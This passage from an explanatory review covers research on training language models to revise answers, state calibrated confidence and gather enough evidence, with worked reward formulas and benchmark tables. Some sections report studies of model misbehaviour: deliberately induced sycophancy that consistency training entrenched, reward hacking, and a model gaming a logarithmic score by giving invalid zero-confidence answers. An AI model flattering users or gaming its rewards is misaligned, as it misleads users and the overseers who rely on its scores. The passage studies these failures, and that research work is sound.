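They also checked whether an instruction could replace the training. When they told the untrained Qwen to keep its answer unless the opposition proved it wrong beyond doubt, its average rose only to 70.3 per cent. They then artificially made the untrained models switch answers as rarely as the trained ones on the nine benchmarks. The trained models were still more accurate, so part of the benefit comes from choosing better when to switch.

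The content of the opposition during training matters too. In one experiment, Qwen was trained against a fixed passage that alleged a lack of rigour but named no error and proposed no answer. Its accuracy after opposition rose by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. Because the passage was never right, this version also gave the model no practice at accepting a valid challenge. Training against arguments from the larger Qwen3-14B raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent was no better than the model itself.

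Criticism is most useful when the critic knows something the model doesn't. Gemini 3.8 Flash challenged the untrained Qwen's first answers, about 53 per cent of which were right. After the challenges, accuracy was 52.3 per cent for the untrained Qwen, 66.4 per cent for the trained one and 51.6 per cent for SCoRe. The trained model benefited from Gemini's criticism, though its own objections had added almost nothing.

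Extra computation probably doesn't explain most of this. Self-Disagreement uses more computation per training step than practice on first answers alone, because the model writes three texts instead of one. But the model trained on first answers had stopped improving under opposition well before its training ended. At test time, a majority vote over 64 final answers from the untrained Qwen reached only 52.2 per cent.

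The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. Qwen3-14B rarely gave up right answers even before training, and its final accuracy rose only from 71.1 to 73.4 per cent. All the models Abbasloo and Cheng trained are much weaker than current ones, and all the questions had answers that a program could check.

### Training revision and checking together

When a model gives two wrong answers and then a correct one, ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole conversation rewards all three. Planted errors raise the same problem. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by splitting successful conversations into separate exercises, in which the model must either improve an earlier answer or judge whether it is correct. The model practises on the wrong answers without being rewarded for having produced them.

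They compared this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B, with ordinary training before the arrow and REVES after it. In the last two columns, the model could make up to four attempts. It either stopped as soon as an attempt matched the answer key, or used its own confidence to decide when to stop and which answer to submit.

| Problems | First answer | Answer key decides | Model's confidence decides |
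|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.9% → 14.9% | 21.4% → 25.9% | 18.7% → 19.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.4% → 9.3% | 13.4% → 22.3% | 12.5% → 15.1% |
| MATH500 | 76.1% → 76.8% | 79.4% → 85.6% | 78.6% → 76.2% |

REVES evidently improves revision. The gains in the middle column can't be explained by better first answers, because first answers got worse on two of the three sets, or by extra attempts, because both models had the same number. But most of the benefit disappears when the model has to decide for itself which answer is right, and on MATH500 it becomes a loss.

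Programming tasks offer a more realistic way to decide when to stop, because the model can run its program on public test cases. The results give it real evidence, as the events calendar does for the library assistant. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, allowing up to 32 attempts with test results raised the ordinary model's score from 18.0 to 23.0 per cent and the REVES model's from 18.9 to 29.5 per cent.

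Both kinds of exercise seem necessary to improve on ordinary training. On AIME 2025, when confidence was used to choose the final answer, the model scored 15.8 per cent after both, 8.3 per cent after revision exercises alone and 7.1 per cent after checking exercises alone. It scored 12.5 per cent after ordinary training with neither. These differences are uncertain because the test has so few problems.

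He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, give the reviser more help. In their "self-revision training", a program checks the model's first answer. If the answer is right, the model rephrases it. Otherwise, the model continues from a sentence marking the answer as wrong and starts over. The researchers keep only revisions that end in a correct answer, and fine-tune the model on about 6,000 of them.

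The model practises writing the revision, and also writing the whole sequence of first attempt, remark and revision from the question alone. Producing the remark itself gives the model some practice at judging its own work. But training on the whole sequence also teaches it to imitate the wrong first attempts, and the trained model writes very long answers full of self-revision. A further stage of training removes much of this and makes the answers about half as long. In this stage, the reviser, which is told whether an answer was right, shows which words the model should have made more or less likely.

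Self-revision training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average over eight mathematics and programming benchmarks from 49.8 to 57.6 per cent, and a further stage raised it to 60.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 53.1 with a comparable amount of computation, so computation does not explain the difference.

He and colleagues also measured revision separately, on AIME 2024 problems. When the model was told whether its first answer was right, revision raised the original model's accuracy by 1.1 points and the trained model's by 5.0. This gain reflects better correction of errors, not better detection, and the method ultimately produces a model that gives better answers at the first attempt.

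Training correction one step at a time has had smaller effects. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, seven models first learned to prefer correct reasoning steps, which raised their average accuracy by about 1.4 points. They then learned to flag and repair a wrong step instead of continuing from it, which added about 1 point. As with Counterfactual Self-Questioning, the models get no direct practice at leaving a correct step alone, because every example in this second stage contains a wrong step.

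### When the model marks its own work

All of these methods need a correct answer to check against, at least during training. For many questions none is available, and a developer may be tempted to use the model's own judgment instead. The model can then earn a reward for any answer it rates as correct, including a wrong one.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this drawback. They used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The model wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly, and learned to prefer the ones it consistently accepted over the ones it consistently rejected. In another version, it revised rejected solutions and learned to prefer the revisions it then accepted.

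Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0 per cent of the puzzles before training. It solved 40.7 per cent after learning from its own verdicts and 42.2 per cent when it also revised its solutions, so criticism and revision added only 1.5 points. Repeated rounds and a gradual move from easy to hard puzzles raised this to 44.8 per cent at best, compared with 53.3 per cent when the verdicts were based on the true answers. With criticism and revision, the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8 per cent, much closer to the 53.6 per cent it reached with true answers. The 1-billion-parameter model hardly improved from self-marking. Self-marking seems to work only when the model is already a fairly good judge.

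Training a model on work it has marked itself can also strengthen its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied consistency training, which trains a model to answer consistently across different attempts or wordings. They deliberately gave models a fault and then applied seven consistency training methods. In one, the model wrote a draft, reviewed it, and was then trained on the improved version.

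Researchers made models sycophantic by training them on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and was always right. The models learned to confirm wrong proposals too. Consistency training then reduced sycophancy in only 25 per cent of 174 runs, and the draft-and-review method increased it by 7.8 percentage points on average. The same methods mostly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored.

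Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how uniform the behaviour is. The sycophantic replies followed one template of agreement and praise, so separate attempts were consistent with each other, while the models gamed their scores in many different ways. Having the same model review an answer gives little protection if the fault in the answer also affects the review.

Plain training on the model's own unreviewed answers barely changed sycophancy, which suggests that choosing or reviewing the answers caused the increase. But sycophancy also rose when Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose the answers, so self-agreement can't be the only cause. The increase averaged 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and was close to zero in those with it. The risk therefore seems greatest when a developer applies consistency training before removing faults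 such as sycophancy, and Africa and Mani recommend testing models for these faults again afterwards.

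## Rewarding accurate confidence and sufficient evidence

Most methods for training self-correction reward answers that turn out to be right, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer with good evidence behind it. Some newer methods are meant to reward what the evidence supports, by scoring either the model's stated confidence or its decision to stop looking for evidence.

### Why a lucky guess earns full marks

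Suppose two library assistants are asked whether the library is open on Sunday. One answers "open" without checking. The other finds no Sunday events on the calendar and answers "closed". If the library is open, an outcome reward gives the first assistant a point and the second nothing. A correct answer gets the same point whether the model claimed to be 51 or 100 per cent sure. "I don't know" gets zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses no points by guessing and isn't rewarded for admitting that it is guessing.

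Over many libraries, the reward slightly favours checking. In the earlier example of 100 similar towns, a model that always answers "open" is right 70 times. If it checks the calendar first and then gives the more probable answer, it is right 76 times. This incentive disappears when a check could change the model's confidence but not its answer.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

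Reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

To find the best confidence to state, let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in square brackets equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the whole expression simplifies to

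Average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability. That average is p², which rises with p, so the more probable answer still gets more reward. After seeing the empty calendar, the library assistant would get an average reward of 0.32 for answering "closed" with 56 per cent confidence, 0.19 for "open" with 44 per cent, and 0.125 for "closed" with 100 per cent.

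The formula also gives a model more reason to look for evidence. Without checking, the assistant can earn 0.7² = 0.49 on average. If it checks the calendar, it earns 0.94² in the 52 per cent of cases where it finds an event and 0.56² in the rest, for an average of about 0.61. This gain of 0.12 is twice the gain from the same check under the right-or-wrong reward. Any informative test raises the average, even one that cannot change the answer, because the average of p² over the possible results is larger than the square of the average p. The models that Damani and colleagues trained could not look anything up, so their experiments don't test this.

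The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, does not work here. It penalises a model that states confidence q by −ln q when its answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Stating the true probability is still optimal, but an honest answer at 50 per cent confidence earns an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best answer is less than about 65 per cent likely to be right.

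Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small guessing game. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at zero. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34 per cent of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not fail this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

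### What RLCR improved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions that require combining two paragraphs of text. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other sets of questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across ten confidence bands.

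| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | Similar questions: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model can achieve a low calibration error by always stating its average accuracy, so a low error alone is not very impressive. If this model had said 62.1 per cent every time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.235. Its actual Brier score was 0.21 with RLCR, compared with 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward. A uniform drop in confidence could therefore have produced most of the improvement, as with the people who wrote objections to their own answers.

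The model also learned, to some extent, to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it is less confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

Before stating its confidence, the RLCR model writes an analysis of where its answer might be mistaken. Damani and colleagues tested whether this self-criticism explained the gain. When they asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on the similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

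On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error to 0.10, from 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, but the model's analyses stayed generic and often ignored the particular steps of the solution. A model can evidently learn to state a useful confidence level even when its analysis contains only routine caveats.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 to improve the analyses it wrote itself. This raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy in other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent, partly because the model often found the right answer and then submitted an unrelated number. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

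Damani and colleagues acknowledge that models are often still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question, and that a model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. The gain also varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error on the similar questions was 0.36 with the right-or-wrong reward and still 0.23 with RLCR.

The fellowship project behind *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* trained a model to forecast real events, with the Brier score as the reward. The model became better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Fine-tuning on examples made calibration worse and improved the separation less than the Brier reward did.

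### Rewarding an agent for continuing to look

An agent that can look things up also has to decide when it has enough evidence. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) train agents to make this decision using reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB).

In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and on each turn the agent either lifts a cup or names one as its answer. Suppose the agent has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty. The red cylinder is now equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

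| Next action | Outcome reward | RLVB reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lift cup 2 | Nothing yet | 0.00 |
| Name cup 4 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | −7.42, right or wrong |

RLVB calculates its reward from the exact posterior. The program that runs the game has the rules built in, so it can apply Bayes' rule without estimating anything. It starts with a probability of 1/4 for each cup, removes the possibilities that contradict the agent's observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The program also has access to the cylinder's location but doesn't use it in this calculation.

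A second program, the teacher, then assigns each action a value by looking ahead from this posterior. In simplified form, the value of naming a cup is the logarithm of the probability that it is right, which is ln ½ = −0.69 for cup 4. Whatever is under cup 2, lifting it would let the agent name the right cup with certainty, so the value of lifting it is ln 1 = 0, minus a small penalty for the extra turn. The teacher lowers the value of answering in situations where the agent tends to name improbable answers.

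The teacher turns these values into probabilities that strongly favour the better action. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action. Here the teacher nearly always lifts a cup, so the agent's reward for lifting one is about 0. Its reward for naming cup 4 is −7.42, because the teacher does that only about 0.06 per cent of the time.

During training, the agent writes several next turns from the same point in the game, and the update reinforces those that score above average. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually compares whole episodes. If two episodes contain the same two lifts but end in different guesses, it reinforces the lifts in the episode with the lucky guess and discourages them in the other.

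An outcome reward still favours lifting a third cup on average, since an immediate guess is right only half the time. But luck averages out only over many episodes, and if every attempt in a group fails, the agent has nothing to learn from. After 50 rounds of training with an outcome reward, every attempt still failed in 19 to 53 per cent of groups, depending on the model.

### More evidence before answering

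Sin and colleagues trained three small models that handle both images and text. HiddenGames tests them on new games of the kinds they trained on, while the other two benchmarks use unfamiliar tasks. Pro-Worlds has picture puzzles that the agent views through a small moving window, and RoboQuest has tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding an odd parcel by weighing. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. The "judged reward", included for comparison, adds a score from another language model, which is given the hidden answer and checks the agent's stated beliefs against it.

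| Benchmark | Untrained | Outcome reward | Judged reward | RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 24.7% | 26.8% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| Pro-Worlds | 17.4% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 30.2% |
| RoboQuest | 34.7% | 32.0% | 49.1% | 59.3% |

RLVB improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. It beat training with the judged reward in eight of the nine. Part of that difference may arise because a judge that has the answer can reward the agent for claiming that the cylinder must be under cup 4, even when the agent has no grounds for the claim. But the two methods used different learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

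The agents also gave better-supported answers. The researchers count evidence as sufficient when the most probable answer has a posterior probability of at least 95 per cent or, in RoboQuest, when the agent has met all the task's evidence requirements. The trained agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51 per cent of HiddenGames episodes, compared with 8 per cent for the untrained models. The figures were 12 and 0.4 per cent in Pro-Worlds, and 74 and 36 per cent in RoboQuest.

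Before each action, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". Untrained models often wrote that several answers were possible and then gave one anyway. They did so on 3 to 68 per cent of the turns on which their evidence was insufficient and their own line named several answers. After RLVB, the range was 0.1 to 2.2 per cent. The reward does not depend on this line, but training reinforces the whole turn, so the agent learned to write the line and to act on it at the same time.

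A reminder was much less effective. After an agent gave its first answer, the software prompted it once to check whether its evidence identified that answer. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points in RoboQuest, but changed it by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks. In the tasks with cups and similar objects, untrained agents mostly repeated their answer.

### What the agents did not learn

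RLVB taught the agents to search for longer, but not to choose more useful steps. From the same positions in HiddenGames, the next step raised the posterior probability of the right answer by 15.6 points for untrained models and 14.8 points for trained ones. Trained and untrained models' steps were also about equally useful on the other two benchmarks.

Sin and colleagues trace this to the reward. A step that reveals nothing only delays the teacher's plan by one turn, which typically lowers the reward by about 0.2, while answering too early can lower it by more than 7. In some training tasks, including the cups, every new object is also an equally good choice. When the researchers changed the rules so that the teacher rejected uninformative steps, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21 to 28 per cent on the training tasks but hardly changed on the two unfamiliar benchmarks.

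The agents' stated beliefs did not become consistently more accurate either. In HiddenGames, one model's stated beliefs exactly matched the remaining possibilities on 60 per cent of turns, up from 48 per cent, while the other two models got slightly worse. In Pro-Worlds, all three got worse, partly because the trained agents reached later and harder positions. In positions that both trained and untrained agents reached, the trained agents were less likely to settle on one answer too soon.

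To separate the effects of better evidence and better judgment, the researchers compared answers given with the same amount of evidence. In HiddenGames, having more evidence raised accuracy by 26.7 points, but answers with equal evidence became less accurate, which lowered it by 8.5 points. The agents now often gathered enough evidence but misread it. On all the benchmarks combined, wrong answers despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4 per cent of episodes to 10–15 per cent.

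The cups task shows how a good test can fail to help. After writing that only one cup was possible, the smaller Qwen3-VL model sometimes took another step before answering. In 46 of 48 such steps, it lifted the cup it had just named. This is a positive test, and it is decisive because lifting the cup shows whether the red cylinder is there. But across this and other tasks, when the model had narrowed the possibilities to one wrong answer and then took an extra step, it named the same wrong answer afterwards 66 per cent of the time.

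Rewarding the stated belief directly did not fix the problem. With an extra reward for stating this belief accurately, the two Qwen3-VL models named the remaining possibilities correctly more often in HiddenGames, but accuracy did not improve on any benchmark. When the smaller model named one answer in its belief line, it now gave that answer 95 per cent of the time even if the evidence still allowed several. Rewarding only the belief line, and not the action, left that model no better than before training in HiddenGames and worse on the other benchmarks.

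The agents also didn't learn when to give up. In Minesweeper, one of the HiddenGames tasks, they kept going after their steps stopped revealing anything, and answered in only 3 to 16 per cent of episodes. A cautious model still needs to stop checking at some point, for example when the library's calendar is the only source and looking at it again would add nothing.

### Imitating a Bayesian, or rewarding what a model learns

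Bayesian teaching also uses posteriors but, as Sin and colleagues describe it in their account of related work, it fine-tunes a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant. For the empty calendar, such an assistant would demonstrate "44 per cent likely to be open", where an answer key would give only "open" or "closed". The student model therefore sees the right degree of doubt, regardless of how the particular case turned out. He and colleagues, who devised the Martingale Score, say that methods of this type tend to need extra structures such as Bayesian networks, which limits their practical use.

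Imitating a Bayesian's actions may not be enough. Sin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the RLVB teacher's actions in games the teacher won, and accuracy rose by only about 2 points on average. Those examples contained no stated beliefs, so this is not a full test of Bayesian teaching.

CURIO and ECHO, which Sin and colleagues also describe, reward each turn of a conversation by how much it improves a belief about something hidden. Suppose such a reward equals the fall in the library assistant's uncertainty. Finding no Sunday events raises that uncertainty from 0.88 to 0.99 bits, so the assistant would receive a reward of −0.11 for a sensible check. The check reduces uncertainty by 0.24 bits on average, so the reward encourages it in the long run, but it penalises the results that should make the model less sure. Rewarding the expected information gain would avoid this, if the developer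 can calculate it.

A reward equal to the probability that the agent gives to the true answer has a more serious flaw if the agent reports that probability itself. An assistant that is 70 per cent sure and says so earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but it would average 0.7 if it claimed to be certain. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) uses this probability as its working measure of belief quality in a theoretical analysis. If it were used to reward stated beliefs, it would teach overconfidence. The Brier score avoids this problem.

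### Training agents to update

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) study agents that overlook what they have just observed. In one simulated household task, an agent sees a knife on a table, then writes that it still needs to find one. The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured how strongly the agents leaned towards "yes" or "no" on questions about the scene. The agents formed a strong, wrong expectation as soon as they had acted, and the observation barely weakened it. The agents succeeded more often when the researchers added a correct description of the scene to the text, so they could do the tasks when they had the correct facts.

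In their remedy, the agent writes what it expected, compares that with what it observed, and then rewrites a running summary of the situation. Developers can add these steps to a prompt or train them into the model. On unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 79.1 per cent with the extra steps. Prompting alone improved the larger DeepSeek V3.2's results by 0.7 to 8 points.

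In the paper's formulas, the agent writes what it expected after the observation is already in the text, so it can adjust its expectation to fit. Having it commit to a prediction before acting would be a stricter test. The summary also replaces most of the agent's earlier history, which could account for some of the improvement.

### Training on the Martingale Score

He et al. suggest training models on their Martingale Score, partly to test the score itself. If training reduced both the Martingale Score and the Brier score, that would be new evidence that the Martingale Score measures something important about reasoning. Nobody appears to have published such a trial yet.

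Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the model's average probabilities should not drift, but they shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers fine-tuned two models so that their early probabilities matched their later ones.

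The drift fell sharply in both models, but calibration improved less reliably. For Llama-3.1-8B, training lowered the calibration error on two of three sets of questions and raised it on the third, whether the prompt contained one sample answer or five. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but does not ensure good calibration. Their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

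Training on the Martingale Score itself would have the same weakness, and measurement error is a further danger. Noise pushes a rational model's score below zero, so training the measured score up to zero would teach the model to entrench its beliefs. The objective would have to include the noise correction that Akke and colleagues use.

Akke and colleagues use a second test, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the squared change in probability, and uncertainty is b(1 − b) for a belief b. On average, movement should equal the reduction in uncertainty. In the library example, the calendar moves the assistant's belief by an average of 0.064 and reduces its uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.21 to 0.146. A model that changes its confidence by tossing a coin would fail this test, because its beliefs would move a lot without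 becoming more certain. A model that never updates would pass, as it does on the Martingale Score.

When the right answers are known, a developer doesn't need either test as a reward. To do well on the Brier score both before and after seeing the evidence, a model has to state its true probability each time, and true probabilities already have the martingale property. Martingale training would be most useful for questions with no known answers, but it isn't enough on its own there because it doesn't reward a model for using evidence.

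### When nobody can calculate the posterior

RLVB needs a task with known rules. Nobody can list every reason why a library's calendar might be empty, or say exactly how probable each one is, so developers who want to train on open-ended questions need a substitute for the exact posterior.

One possibility is to use exact posteriors only in training and hope that the habit carries over. The RoboQuest results are encouraging because the agents gained 14 to 33 points without a posterior for those tasks. But RoboQuest tasks still have definite answers and evidence requirements. *Contextual Belief Management in Large Language Models* (2026) offers similar text tasks that could also be used for training. In these, a model has to discover a rule or find a fault in a circuit, and a program can check its beliefs exactly after every turn. Prompting models to keep track of their beliefs helped only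 a little on these tasks.

A developer can reward forecasts by waiting for the outcome and applying the Brier score. Luck affects each reward but averages out over many questions. The method works only for questions that eventually have an answer, and it doesn't show which step of a long investigation was wrong.

Another substitute is an estimate of when an agent's beliefs have drifted too far from the facts. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* describes *T³*, a method that ends a training episode early when indirect signs suggest this has happened, so that useless later steps do not distort the credit for earlier ones. It produced gains of up to 30 per cent on two sets of tasks. A developer could also ask another language model to estimate the posterior from the evidence the agent has seen, without showing it the answer. That would remove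 the reward for claims that are correct by luck, but a one-sided argument could still mislead the second model.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tried a reward for coverage on questions without agreed answers. The reward was the share of the considerations in a human-written response that the model also mentioned. Unlike imitation, this doesn't penalise the model for raising points the writer missed or for reaching a different conclusion. The model became better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at judging them. Following this training with Brier-score training on forecasts worked poorly, although the two seem to teach complementary skills.

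Developers could also build on the RLCR training data, in which some evidence was removed on purpose. If they delete the paragraph containing the answer, they know that the remaining text is insufficient without calculating a posterior. They could then reward an agent for searching further when the paragraph is missing and for answering when it is present. However, they still wouldn't know how much a partial clue, such as an empty calendar, should change the agent's confidence.
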